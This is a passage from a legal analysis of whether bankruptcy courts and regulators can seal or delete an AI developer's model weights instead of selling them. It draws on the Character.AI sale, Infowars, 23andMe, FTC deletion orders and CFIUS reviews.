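The exclusion of minors may be narrower than the states wanted. They argued that state law barred the sale of chats that users wrote as minors. Under the company's wording, someone who used the app at 15 and is now 18 might count as an adult, and their old chats would then go to the buyer. The same could be true of a child who gave a false age when signing up.

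The company did not credit the states with the change. The states' objection is the most obvious explanation, but the buyer also had its own reasons to avoid the data. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. The minors' accounts made up about a tenth of the U.S. total, probably earned little, and carried a high risk of lawsuits, so giving them up may have cost the buyer almost nothing.

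The company moved the sale hearing from December 3 and 4 to December 7 and 8. It expects both deals to close around December 31 if the judge approves them, which had not happened as of early December. The states can press the objections they have already made, but the court's rules limit new ones. Under the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, objections made after the auction may concern how the company conducted it, changes to a stalking horse's contract, or a winning bidder that was not already a stalking horse. Smirks and Pangs was already a stalking horse, so a new objector who learned about the buyer only in December would be too late to challenge its selection.

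### Whether anyone asked to seal or delete the models

The states came closest to requesting a freeze. According to Jones, their November 20 filing asked the judge to exclude from the sale certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained information. Hong and Bot Mutiny focus on chats and other personal data when describing the same objection, which suggests that the models were a secondary concern.

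Leaving a model out of a sale does not freeze it, and these weights would have stayed with Character Technologies. To get a freeze, the states would have needed an order requiring someone to seal or delete the weights, and money to carry it out. The states pointed the judge toward deletion by citing the Federal Trade Commission's orders, but Jones describes a request to exclude the models and mentions no request to destroy them.

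The states singled out those models because of how the company had obtained its training data. That argument doesn't depend on a model's capabilities. It could apply to a harmless chatbot trained on children's messages, but not to a model that could help someone build a weapon if its developer had acquired all the data lawfully. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of both the data and the models until it can establish how the company built them. That is also a question about data, and the court could still approve the sale after a careful review.

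Jones's concern identifies a weakness in the company's deal. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains its models on users' interactions. Models sometimes retain personal information from their training data, and people can sometimes extract it. Keeping children's accounts out of the sale would not remove whatever the models had learned from children's chats. According to the states' filings, the company told the proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. With those records, a court might be able to separate the affected models from the others instead of having to choose between selling all of them and selling none.

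The judge ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court on how a sale would affect consumers' privacy. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office and the states had both wanted one. On November 18, 13 days before the auction, the U.S. Trustee named Lucy L. Thomson, a data privacy expert. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), the ombudsman is to review any proposed sale that involves user accounts, chat data, sensitive personal information, or "AI-related assets and platform operations".

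That description covers the models, so Thomson could tell the judge that selling them would expose personal information. But the job is to advise on privacy, and nobody was similarly assigned to test what the models could do or assess how a new owner might use them. This was probably a small omission for Character.AI's models, since anyone could already download open-weight models like the ones the company was adapting. If a frontier developer went bankrupt, a court could follow the same procedure and never hear from an expert on the model's most serious risks.

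### How far the case tests the argument

Character.AI's experience suggests that bankruptcy can keep AI work going when it would otherwise have stopped. Before the bankruptcy, about 28 parties had produced only one proposal, which was unworkable, and they blamed the company's legal troubles. In bankruptcy, the platform attracted at least two bidders. The prospect of a court order shielding the buyer from claims over past chats probably helped, because it addressed part of what had deterred earlier buyers. A lower price may have helped too, and the company's debts and staff had changed since the earlier talks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the ability to sell free and clear of claims is a reason to expect some AI services to survive failures that would have closed them outside bankruptcy.

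The auction is weaker evidence on whether weights are worth more sold than frozen, because Smirks and Pangs bought a working app with a brand and millions of users, and it is impossible to tell how much of the price was for the models. The buyer might have paid nearly as much without them and adapted another free model, although it would have needed time and engineers to make the characters behave as users expected. Excluding the models would then have cost creditors a modest sum, but if the service could not have run without them, creditors might have lost most of the $32 million.

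The auction also did not test whether a judge would accept a lower bid from someone who promised to seal the models. No such bid is known, and few people would have had a reason to make one. Paying more than $32 million to shut down a model adapted from free ones would have done little for public safety, since a competitor could have built something similar. The lack of such a bid is therefore weak evidence about whether governments, philanthropists or rival developers would bid to seal a more dangerous model.

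The case is more informative about what objectors can achieve. The states had bankruptcy lawyers, statutes to enforce and, in at least two cases, claims of their own against the company. They filed within two days and secured an independent adviser. After they objected, the court made the company reveal who was behind the buyer, and the company dropped children's accounts from the sale. They did not stop the auction or, by early December, get the models removed from it. A safety group that wanted to freeze a model would probably begin with fewer lawyers, no claim against the company and no statute about model capabilities to enforce. It would also be trying to freeze the asset the buyer needed to run the business.

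## Earlier sales that set price against other interests

Four earlier sales test the argument's third premise, that courts approve the most valuable bid, because in each one somebody cared about more than the price. The assets were Alex Jones's Infowars, 23andMe's genetic data, a New Jersey hospital and FTX's shares in Anthropic. The hospital sale was the only one in which a court let a lower bid win for reasons other than money. None of the four courts approved a buyer who planned to keep the asset out of use.

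### The Onion's bid for Infowars

Jones used Infowars to claim that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, which killed 26 people, was a hoax. Victims' families won defamation judgments of well over $1 billion, and Jones filed for bankruptcy in 2022. By late 2024 a Chapter 7 trustee, Christopher Murray, was selling the assets of Jones's media company, Free Speech Systems, to pay part of that debt.

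Murray received two bids. First United American Companies, a business connected to Jones, offered $3.5 million in cash, and the parent company of the satirical news site The Onion offered $1.75 million in cash. But GBH (2024) reported that families who had sued in Connecticut backed The Onion's bid by giving up some of the money they were entitled to, so that other creditors would collect more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) put the amount they would give up at $750,000. The Onion's side valued the whole package at more than $7 million, using the same kind of calculation as the group that waived its claims in the earlier example of a bid for a frontier developer.

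The Onion planned to remove Jones, relaunch the site as a parody and promote gun violence prevention. Bloomberg Government's *Alex Jones' Infowars Sale Hinges on More Money and Less Secrecy* (2024) called this an effort to "buy and bury" Infowars. The Onion's plan was the closest to a freeze of any bid in these four cases, although it wanted the name, the website and the audience for its own use.

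Murray chose The Onion. On December 10, 2024, after two days of testimony in Houston, Judge Christopher Lopez refused to approve the sale. He mostly criticized how Murray had run the auction. Murray had canceled a live auction and asked for sealed final offers, and Lopez thought the process was "doomed" from that moment. He also found the value of The Onion's bid unclear, since people read its terms differently and the proposed sale order changed at the last minute. According to CNN (2024), he said the process "simply did not maximize value in any way".

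Courthouse News' *Judge rejects proposed sale of Infowars assets to The Onion* reported that Lopez declined to name First United the winner, because he thought even its higher cash bid of $3.5 million was too low given the size of Jones's debts. He told Murray to find more money and left the method up to him.

Lopez's refusal was not based on the families' waiver or The Onion's plans for the site. When Jones's side attacked the waiver, Lopez answered, "So what?" He said smart lawyers could be creative in a case with a billion-dollar judgment. He also rejected the accusation that Murray and The Onion had colluded, and found that everyone had acted in good faith.

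That finding makes the decision unusual, because judges normally defer to a trustee who has acted in good faith. Bruce Markell, a former bankruptcy judge, told Bloomberg Government that the ruling was "odd" for this reason. In more than eight hours of testimony, Murray said The Onion's offer was better for creditors under every scenario he had analyzed.

A group that wanted to seal Exemplar's weights could use the same kind of waiver, but it should expect close scrutiny of the waiver's value. It would do better to agree on a formula with the trustee before the auction and to bid openly, so that rivals can respond. Lopez's ruling is weak evidence about anything beyond that, because he gave it orally late at night, it does not bind other judges, and the sums were tiny compared with what a frontier model might sell for.

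Infowars also had property that the trustee could not deliver. The social network X argued that Jones's accounts belonged to X and that nobody could transfer them without its consent. Murray agreed in a settlement that a buyer would get the content of Infowars's accounts but not the accounts. A company that licensed its model to Exemplar could raise a similar objection.

### How Infowars closed without a sale

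In February 2025 Lopez rejected a settlement among the families that would have allowed a second auction. Bloomberg Government's *Alex Jones Bankruptcy Judge Denies Sandy Hook Families' Deal* (2025) reports that the settlement included claims against Free Speech Systems, whose own bankruptcy case had ended the year before. In March he rejected a new bid from First United and said he would not require another auction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alex Jones Bankruptcy Judge Rejects Latest Infowars Asset Bid* (2025).

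The dispute then moved to the Texas state courts. Collins (2025) reported that in August 2025 Judge Maya Guerra Gamble appointed a receiver to take over the Infowars assets and sell them for the families' benefit. Jones's lawyers argued that the legal status of those assets was unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Alex Jones Bankruptcy Doesn't Shield Infowars Assets, Judge Says* (2025) reported that in October Lopez held that the automatic stay in Jones's personal bankruptcy did not protect the assets.

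Jones's appeals still prevented a permanent sale, so in April 2026 the receiver proposed a temporary license. The Onion's affiliate would pay $81,000 a month for six months, or $486,000 in all, for exclusive use of the Infowars name and web addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Onion Aims to Seize Alex Jones' Infowars in License Deal* (2026). Before the state judge could approve the deal, a Texas appeals court blocked any transfer of the assets. Law360's *Texas Justices Reject Sandy Hook Families' Infowars Appeal* reported that the Texas Supreme Court left the block in place.

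By then the receiver had run out of money and, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Onion's Infowars Takeover Follows Complicated Legal Journey*, could not pay the rent. KERA News (2026) reported that the platform shut down after he refused to keep covering its operating costs. Infowars therefore closed for lack of funding, about a year and a half after a judge had turned down a buyer who wanted to end it in its existing form.

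Newsday's *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win* (2026) reports that the families had still collected nothing by August 2026 and that the license was on hold. Jones's appeals of the judgments would probably have caused some of that delay anyway. But creditors who had backed the lower cash bid gained nothing from the judge's insistence on a higher one.

Jones, meanwhile, kept broadcasting on other websites and selling merchandise worth millions of dollars a year. Taking over Infowars could deprive him of a brand and an audience, but he could still start again. A buyer who sealed Exemplar's weights would face a version of this problem, since the engineers who trained the model could join another company and build a similar one.

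### The auction of 23andMe

23andMe sells DNA tests that use saliva samples to tell customers about their ancestry and health risks. It filed for Chapter 11 in St. Louis in March 2025, partly because of legal claims over a 2023 data breach that affected about 7 million customers. Its genetic records were extremely sensitive, and customers could not change their DNA if a new owner misused the records.

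Judge Brian Walsh's June 2025 *Memorandum Opinion* for the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri describes the bidding for 23andMe. A committee of independent directors ran a three-day auction with seven bidders and an opening bid of $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won with $256 million. The backup bidder, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a new nonprofit created and funded by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive.

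After the auction closed, TTAM offered $305 million. Regeneron objected to 23andMe considering the late bid, but then supported the company's proposal for one more round. Walsh approved that round with TTAM's offer as the starting price, and Regeneron did not raise its bid.

The late offer was 19 percent higher than the winning one, compared with 11 percent for the late offer the judge rejected in the Instant Brands case. The two decisions suggest that judges have discretion over late offers, and that a safety group could not be sure of keeping a model it had won at auction if a rival came back with a much larger offer before the sale hearing.

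### What the privacy ombudsman recommended

Congress created the consumer privacy ombudsman in 2005 for sales like this one. Section 363(b)(1) applies if a company has told customers that it will not transfer their personal information to outsiders, and that policy is in effect when the company files for bankruptcy. The company may then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a judge approves it after an ombudsman has been appointed. To approve the sale, the judge must consider its circumstances and find that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

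Under section 332, the U.S. Trustee appoints a disinterested person as consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman may speak at the sale hearing and can advise the judge about the company's privacy policy, the potential gains or losses of privacy for customers, the costs and benefits to them, and possible alternatives. The ombudsman cannot veto the sale.

23andMe first asked the court to rule that it did not need a privacy ombudsman, then agreed to one. The ombudsman, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, filed a report of more than 200 pages on June 11, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). 23andMe's formal privacy statement had said since 2007 that customers' data might be sold with the company's assets, but other pages of its website promised customers that they controlled their genetic information. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman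 Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025) reported that Richards could not "conclude with certainty" that the sale was consistent with the company's promises. He also could not rule out that it would violate state genetic privacy laws.

He recommended that 23andMe get separate, express consent from each customer before transferring their data. If the court would not require this, he proposed that the buyer take control of the data but not use it until the customer agreed. His third and weakest option was to notify customers of the sale and remind them that they could delete their data. He also wanted the buyer to make a binding promise not to use genetic data against customers' interests.

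The second option resembles sealing, because the buyer would hold the records but could not use them until someone outside the deal gave permission. A similar order for Exemplar's weights might let a buyer take the model but not run it until an independent evaluator had approved it. However, section 363(b)(1) concerns personal information, and the Code has no equivalent provision for the dangers a model poses.

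### Why the judge approved the 23andMe sale

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They titled their filing *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025), disputing whose property the company was selling. Many of them settled or stopped actively opposing the sale before Walsh ruled, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to oppose it.

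TTAM had by then made several promises:

- It would keep 23andMe's privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data and opt out of research in perpetuity.
- It would obey privacy laws even if its nonprofit status exempted it.
- It would accept limits on any later merger, sale or bankruptcy involving the data.
- It would not share personal information with insurance companies.
- It would set up an independent privacy board within 90 days and give customers two years of identity-theft monitoring.

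Laws in the five remaining states generally require a DNA testing company to get a customer's separate consent before transferring genetic data. 23andMe and TTAM replied that the Bankruptcy Code overrode those laws because 23andMe's privacy policy allowed the sale. Walsh rejected that argument, which no court seemed to have considered before. He noted that ordinary laws restrict the sale of firearms, human organs and endangered species, and that nothing in the Code suggests a trustee may ignore them. He said the Code might still override a state law if the law directly frustrated a clear aim of Congress or if a company could not possibly comply with it.

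The states won that point but lost the case because of how 23andMe structured the deal. The company would move its data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that moving data to the company's own subsidiary did not count as a transfer to an outsider under the state laws, and that those laws did not regulate who owned a testing company. California's lawyer, Bernard Eskandari, protested in court that "everyone knows that this is a sale of DNA to a third party", according to Insurance Journal's *California Fails to Stop 23andMe Founder From Re-Acquiring Company* (2025). Walsh called it a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense", according to MPR News' *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe* (2025).

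A law that banned only the transfer of dangerous model weights could have the same gap. Exemplar could put its weights in a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary, and a judge who followed Walsh might conclude that nobody had transferred the weights to an outsider. Legislators could prevent this by also regulating changes in ownership.

Walsh also compared the sale with what would probably happen if he refused it. TTAM could have become the owner of the reorganized company through a Chapter 11 plan. No data would have changed hands, so the state consent laws would not have applied. The plan would have taken months and, by the company's estimate, cost the estate at least $20 million. TTAM's additional privacy promises would not have applied. Walsh concluded that an order requiring consent would probably push the parties toward the plan and leave customers with less protection.

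This reasoning could help or hurt a proposal to protect the public from Exemplar's model. A judge might attach safeguards to a sale if the alternative was a slower deal that nobody would pay for. But if a buyer could avoid the safeguards by buying the company through a plan, the judge would have little reason to insist on them.

Creditors also had a strong case for the sale. Most of 23andMe's main creditors were current or former customers affected by the data breach, and apart from some insurance, the sale was their only obvious source of compensation. The states were defending customers' privacy, but blocking the deal could have cost many of those same customers money. The people suing Exemplar for harm could face the same conflict, but others whom the model might hurt in the future would receive none of the proceeds.

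The case does not show how much money a judge would give up for privacy, because TTAM's bid was $49 million higher than Regeneron's and also came with privacy protections that Walsh considered an improvement for many customers. Walsh also wrote that "there is nothing a court can do to ensure" that customers' data stays protected after a sale closes, although later laws and lawsuits could still apply to the buyer. The same limitation would apply to a buyer's promise to keep a model sealed.

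By the time of the sale hearing, about 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, had deleted their accounts since the bankruptcy began, leaving about 13 million. The deletions removed data from the estate, and creditors could not stop them because the right to delete existed before the bankruptcy. For an AI model, the closest equivalent would be a contract giving someone outside the company the power to order the weights deleted. Without such a right, an outsider would have to persuade the judge.

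California appealed. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* reported that District Judge Schelp doubted the state had standing, because it had not shown that the sale harmed its people. Schelp also thought California had failed to show that the sale would violate its genetic privacy law. The judge kept a short pause in place so that the state could go to the Eighth Circuit, but the sale went ahead.

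In July 2026, Walsh held that 23andMe's Chapter 11 plan prevented California from seeking damages from the company's successor over the 2023 data breach, but that the state could still pursue non-monetary remedies, according to Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026). A state might therefore still be able to seek changes in a bankrupt AI developer's conduct even if it could not seek damages.

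### A hospital that could choose the lower bid

The clearest exception to the highest-price rule involved United Healthcare System, a nonprofit that ran an adult hospital and the Children's Hospital of New Jersey in Newark. In early 1997 it told the state's health commissioner that it was on the verge of closing. United negotiated with several bidders before filing for bankruptcy and chose St. Barnabas Health Care System (Sills Cummis, 2006).

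St. Barnabas had not made the highest bid, and the bankruptcy court refused to approve the sale. The federal district court in New Jersey reversed that decision in March 1997. It accepted that a nonprofit's managers could consider its charitable mission as well as the price, and it thought courts should treat healthcare institutions differently from other insolvent businesses.

King & Spalding cites the decision as an early example of courts taking a nonprofit's mission into account when comparing bids. The firm writes that "cash is king" in an ordinary section 363 sale. According to Sills Cummis, the tension in such cases arises because bankruptcy courts focus mainly on repaying creditors, while state law addresses how the sale of a healthcare business affects the community.

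The decision would help a nonprofit AI developer whose founding documents named safety as its purpose. Its managers could argue they were entitled to prefer a buyer who would keep the model secure, and the rules on nonprofit transfers might support them. A for-profit company like Exemplar would have a weaker argument, even with a public benefit in its charter, because the New Jersey court relied on the seller's charitable status. Hampson's proposal would extend similar reasoning to public benefit corporations, but the proposal is not settled law.

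Even for a nonprofit, the analogy is imperfect. United's mission was to treat patients, and the court could protect that mission by choosing a buyer who would continue it. To freeze AI work, a court would have to accept less money from a buyer who would stop it. The hospital also had identifiable patients in Newark who would lose care if the wrong bidder won, whereas the people a model might endanger usually cannot be identified in advance. A 1997 decision by one district court also does not bind judges in Delaware or Texas, where many large companies file.

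### FTX's shares in Anthropic

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX spent about $500 million on Anthropic shares before it collapsed in November 2022. By 2024 the shares amounted to about 8 percent of Anthropic. The FTX estate sold roughly two-thirds of them that March for $884 million and the rest a few months later for about $452 million, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer in the first round was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund.

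CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors as buyers of the FTX estate's stake in the company on national security grounds, and that Anthropic's founders had a right to challenge prospective buyers. Neither the bankruptcy court nor the FTX estate imposed this restriction. It may have lowered the price by reducing the number of bidders, but nobody knows what a Saudi fund would have offered.

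Anthropic, which was solvent, could influence who bought FTX's shares in it because those shares came with limits that predated FTX's bankruptcy. If Anthropic itself had been bankrupt, its managers would have been the sellers, and they would have had to explain to creditors why they excluded a rich bidder.

The price looks very low in hindsight. It implied that all of Anthropic was worth about $17 billion. If the company is now worth $1.75 trillion, eight percent of it would be worth $140 billion, but FTX's stake would have shrunk as Anthropic issued new shares to investors and employees. The table shows what the stake would now be worth under three assumptions about this dilution.

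| FTX's share of Anthropic after dilution | Value of the stake | Multiple of the 2024 sale price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | $105 billion | about 79 |
| 4 percent | $70 billion | about 52 |
| 2 percent | $35 billion | about 26 |

The estate did not breach its duty to maximize value merely because the shares later rose. That duty concerns what a seller can reasonably know and obtain at the time, and FTX's customers had been waiting for their money since 2022. Still, the example weakens a common objection to delay. Creditors of a failed developer will say that waiting costs them money. This is usually true of model weights, which lose value as newer models overtake them, but FTX held shares in a company that kept producing newer models, and waiting would have brought a higher price.

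The sale is weak evidence of how a court would treat the weights themselves, because a buyer of FTX's shares acquired a financial interest in Anthropic but no copy of its AI model, Claude. Excluding Saudi investors affected who would profit from the company, while excluding a buyer of weights would determine who could run the model and remove its safeguards. The security argument for restricting buyers would therefore be stronger for weights, but bidders would also have more reason to pay for access.

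### When other interests changed the result

Premise 3 is too strong if taken literally, since the New Jersey court allowed a lower bid to win and Lopez rejected both the highest cash offer and the offer the trustee considered most valuable. But the exceptions are narrow. Concerns other than price had the most influence when they came from the seller's own legal purpose, as at the hospital, or from an existing right, such as Anthropic's say over buyers or 23andMe customers' power to delete their data. The states in the 23andMe case had no share in the seller's purpose and no veto, but the buyer was willing to make promises that did not reduce its bid. The attorneys general were in a similar position when Character.AI dropped minors' accounts from its sale.

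A proposal to seal a model would be harder to accommodate in this way. A buyer who promises to respect customers' privacy can still earn money from the business, so the promise may cost creditors little, but a promise never to run a model removes most of the reason to pay for it. The Infowars bidders came closest to overcoming this problem, because the families were creditors and valued Jones's removal enough to give up part of their own recovery.

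None of these four courts held that a buyer must keep an asset in use. Lopez did not object to The Onion ending Infowars as its audience knew it, and creditors normally have no reason to care what happens to property once they have been paid. A bidder with enough money could therefore probably buy Exemplar's weights and delete them without justifying the plan. None of the courts had to decide the harder case, in which a bidder offers less than a rival and asks the judge to count public safety as part of the price.

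## Laws and government orders that can block a sale

The argument's fourth premise, that no other law intervenes, is false for many kinds of property. Bankruptcy courts routinely apply environmental, consumer protection and national security laws that leave creditors with less money. A valid government order to freeze a model would usually bind a bankrupt developer too. But as of December 2026, no US statute expressly lets an agency seal or delete a model because of what it can do. Existing powers apply mainly when a company has built or used a model unlawfully, or when a buyer is foreign.

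### The duty to obey the law while managing property

The basic rule is in the federal judicial code rather than the Bankruptcy Code. Section 959(b), reproduced in FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 959*, requires trustees and debtors in possession to manage property "according to the requirements of the valid laws of the State" where it is located, as an owner would have to. Federal laws apply to the estate even without this rule.

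A bankrupt company's lack of money does not excuse it from following state law. *Judicial Code 959(b) and the Stay Part II*, an American Bankruptcy Institute article, describes Wilner Wood, a bankrupt company in Maine that could not afford to meet the requirements for a state air emission license. The bankruptcy judge temporarily blocked the state's decision to deny the license. A district court lifted that order because section 959(b) has no exception for companies that find state law inconvenient or burdensome.

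The rule also governs a trustee's day-to-day use of property. In *Chaffee Aggregates*, a trustee claimed the right to operate a gravel pit in the town of Sardinia. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of New York found that the town had not violated the automatic stay and that section 959(b) set the standard for what the trustee could do there.

But section 959(b) only puts a trustee in the same position as any other owner. If a state banned the transfer of models that could help people make biological weapons, Exemplar's trustee would have to obey. If a solvent developer could lawfully sell the same model to the same buyer, nobody could use section 959(b) to object to the trustee's sale. Thomas Jackson and Douglas Baird wanted this result.

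### Why regulators can act despite the automatic stay

Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code exempts governments from the automatic stay when they enforce their "police and regulatory power". They can start or continue a case and enforce any resulting order, except one to pay money.

Since 1998 the exemption has also let governments take control of estate property for regulatory purposes. Congress added this power in a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the exemption also covers the international body that enforces the treaty. An agency with the legal power to take custody of dangerous model weights could do so under the same exemption without first asking the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay.

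Exemplar's creditors might argue that the agency was abusing its power by issuing a freeze order, but they would normally have to do so before the agency or in the court that reviews its decisions, not in bankruptcy court. In *Board of Governors v. MCorp Financial* (1991), a bankrupt bank holding company tried to stop proceedings by the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court refused to make the exemption depend on a bankruptcy judge first deciding whether the regulator was acting legitimately.

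Private plaintiffs get no such exemption. The Copyright Act lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, and The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models in its 2023 lawsuit. If a publisher had a similar case pending against Exemplar, the stay would stop it, and the trustee could sell the model in the meantime.

### Orders to act and demands for money

A government order to do or stop doing something generally binds the estate, but a demand for money is a claim, so the government joins the other creditors. The leading case on the difference is *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985).

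William Kovacs ran a chemical waste business in Hamilton, Ohio. In 1979 he agreed to a court order that required him to stop polluting, remove waste and pay the state $75,000. He did not comply, so a state court put a receiver in charge of the site. Kovacs then filed for personal bankruptcy, and Ohio tried to obtain part of his income to pay for the cleanup. The Supreme Court unanimously held that his duty to clean up had become a debt that bankruptcy could discharge, because he no longer controlled the site and the receiver wanted only money from him.

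The justices limited the decision by writing that anyone in possession of the site, including someone who bought it from the receiver or the bankruptcy trustee, would still have to obey Ohio's environmental laws. So a buyer who takes property free and clear of old claims must still use it legally.

Lower courts have since treated many expensive orders as binding. In 2009 the Seventh Circuit held that a bankruptcy had not discharged Apex Oil's duty to clean up contaminated groundwater in Illinois, at an estimated cost of $150 million. The court reasoned that the statute behind the order did not entitle the government to accept money instead. The Third Circuit had reasoned similarly in *Torwico Electronics* (1993), which involved a hazard that was still leaking.

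These cases suggest how courts would treat different orders to Exemplar.

| Government order | Likely treatment in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Do not run, copy or transfer the weights | Binds the estate |
| Delete every copy | Binds the estate, which pays for the work |
| Pay a $30 million fine for past violations | A claim, so the government waits with other creditors |
| Repay the government for storing the weights | A claim, possibly with priority over unsecured creditors |

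The amount that creditors lose does not determine which orders bind the estate. In the earlier $100 million sale, unsecured creditors shared $20 million. A $30 million fine that ranked equally with their $200 million of claims would take about $2.6 million of that money. An order to delete the weights might lower the sale price by $20 million and leave unsecured creditors with nothing, but they would have less power to resist it than to resist the fine.

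An agency could still weaken its position by writing the order badly. If it took the weights away and billed Exemplar for the work, its case would look like *Kovacs*. If it ordered whoever held the weights to keep them sealed, with no option to pay instead, the order would be much harder to treat as a debt.

### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

US regulators have made companies destroy models. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2019 it ordered the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, which had filed for bankruptcy the year before, to delete personal data it had obtained from Facebook users by deception and any algorithms derived from that data. In 2021 the Commission required the photo app developer Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. A 2022 settlement imposed a similar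 requirement on the diet company WW over children's data.

The Commission's case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid is a better precedent for a dangerous model. The company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters. The Commission alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In one incident, employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

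Rite Aid filed for Chapter 11 in October 2023. Two months later it agreed to a Federal Trade Commission order banning it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The order also required it to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same. Both the bankruptcy court and a federal district court had to approve the order. A company in bankruptcy can therefore agree to destroy models despite its duty to creditors.

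Rite Aid's creditors had little reason to resist, because the company had stopped using the system three years earlier and the company's value lay in its stores and prescriptions. The case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the model were the main asset, but stronger evidence about the grounds for deletion. The Commission objected partly to how Rite Aid had used the technology and whom it had hurt, whereas the Everalbum and WW orders concerned how the companies had obtained their data. The states that objected to Character.AI's sale relied on the Commission's data cases when they asked the judge to exclude certain models from the sale.

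The Commission could try to extend the Rite Aid theory to Exemplar. A practice is legally unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. If Exemplar had released a model that repeatedly helped criminals defraud people, the Commission could ask for the model to be deleted as part of the remedy. The Commission would have a harder time showing that Exemplar acted unfairly by selling a model that a future owner might misuse. The Third Circuit held in 2019 that the Commission can seek an injunction in federal court only against a violation that is happening or about to happen. Nearly all of the Commission's deletion orders have come from settlements, so courts have rarely considered how far its power to order deletion extends.

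The Commission has also intervened directly in a bankruptcy sale. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failed online toy retailer that had promised never to share customers' information, for offering its customer list for sale. A proposed settlement would have let a suitable buyer take the list. Instead, a Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart paid $50,000 in 2001 to have it destroyed, so the creditors received some money and no buyer got the list. Exemplar's creditors would expect a much larger payment for the company's weights, but a lawsuit that discourages buyers, combined with a modest payment, could work again.

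### Who pays for secure storage

The estate pays to guard the weights while it looks for a buyer. It is less clear who should pay after a government order makes the weights impossible to sell.

The same problem arose with disused oil wells in a case that Swanson discusses. Texas law required a bankrupt company to plug its worthless wells, and the state paid to plug them, then sought repayment. The Fifth Circuit treated the cost as an administrative expense, which is paid before ordinary unsecured claims. On that reasoning, if a state lawfully ordered Exemplar to seal its weights, then paid for storage because Exemplar did not, the state would have a good claim to early repayment.

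A Chapter 7 trustee might argue that selling a company's property is different from managing it. The bankruptcy court in *In re Wall Tube & Metal Products* accepted that argument when Tennessee sought repayment for dealing with hazardous chemicals at a closed factory, holding that section 959(b) did not apply to a trustee who was only liquidating the estate. The Sixth Circuit reversed in 1987 and allowed the state's costs as an administrative expense. It reasoned that the estate could not keep the site in violation of state law or abandon it to escape that law.

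People who had nothing to do with the model could end up paying for its storage. In the earlier $80 million sale without the weights, the last of the money went to the $5 million owed to employees and tax authorities. If secure storage cost $200,000 a month for a year, that extra $2.4 million would be paid first, and employees and tax authorities would receive $2.6 million instead of $5 million.

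Creditors might also ask the government to compensate them for the lost value of the weights. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and a lender's claim on collateral is a form of property. But the Supreme Court decided in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) that Virginia did not have to pay landowners for diseased cedar trees it ordered them to cut down to protect nearby apple orchards. An agency could rely on that case if it had good evidence of danger, but it might have to pay if its evidence were weaker.

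### When the estate closes

A sealing order can remain in force after the estate it binds no longer exists. Exemplar would still be legally responsible after its Chapter 7 case closed, but the threat of a fine would have little effect on a company with no assets. The state might be able to object to the trustee abandoning the property by citing the limits on abandoning hazardous property. New York made that argument about toxic waste in *City of New York v. Quanta Resources Corp*, relying partly on section 959(b). Even a successful objection would not settle who should hold the property for years afterward.

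Deletion avoids most of this problem, because the trustee can finish it and report to the court before the case ends. If the government wants to preserve the weights for research or as evidence, it will probably have to take custody of them or pay someone else to. When General Motors reorganized with federal money, it left behind dozens of polluted sites. A trust set up in 2011 took over 89 properties, with about $773 million to clean and resell them. A trust for model weights would need far less money, but it would need permanent funding because it would have nothing to sell at the end.

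### Reviews of foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block the deal or reverse it after it closes. In 2018, Congress directed the committee to clarify that its jurisdiction includes deals arising from a bankruptcy.

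A123 Systems, a Massachusetts battery maker that had received a large federal grant, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware in October 2012. Johnson Controls, an American company, opened the bidding at $125 million for the automotive business. Wanxiang, the American arm of a Chinese car parts maker, won most of A123 for about $257 million. Members of Congress objected that taxpayers had helped pay for the technology. The bankruptcy judge approved the sale that December, and CFIUS cleared it in January 2013.

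A123 had prepared for the review by keeping its defense contracts out of the sale. An American company, Navitas Systems, bought the defense business for $2.25 million. Creditors therefore received most of the highest offer, while the government kept the most sensitive work away from a Chinese owner. Exemplar could separate its government contracts in the same way, but it could not easily divide the model. A buyer who acquired the weights to run a customer service product would also get any hacking ability the model had.

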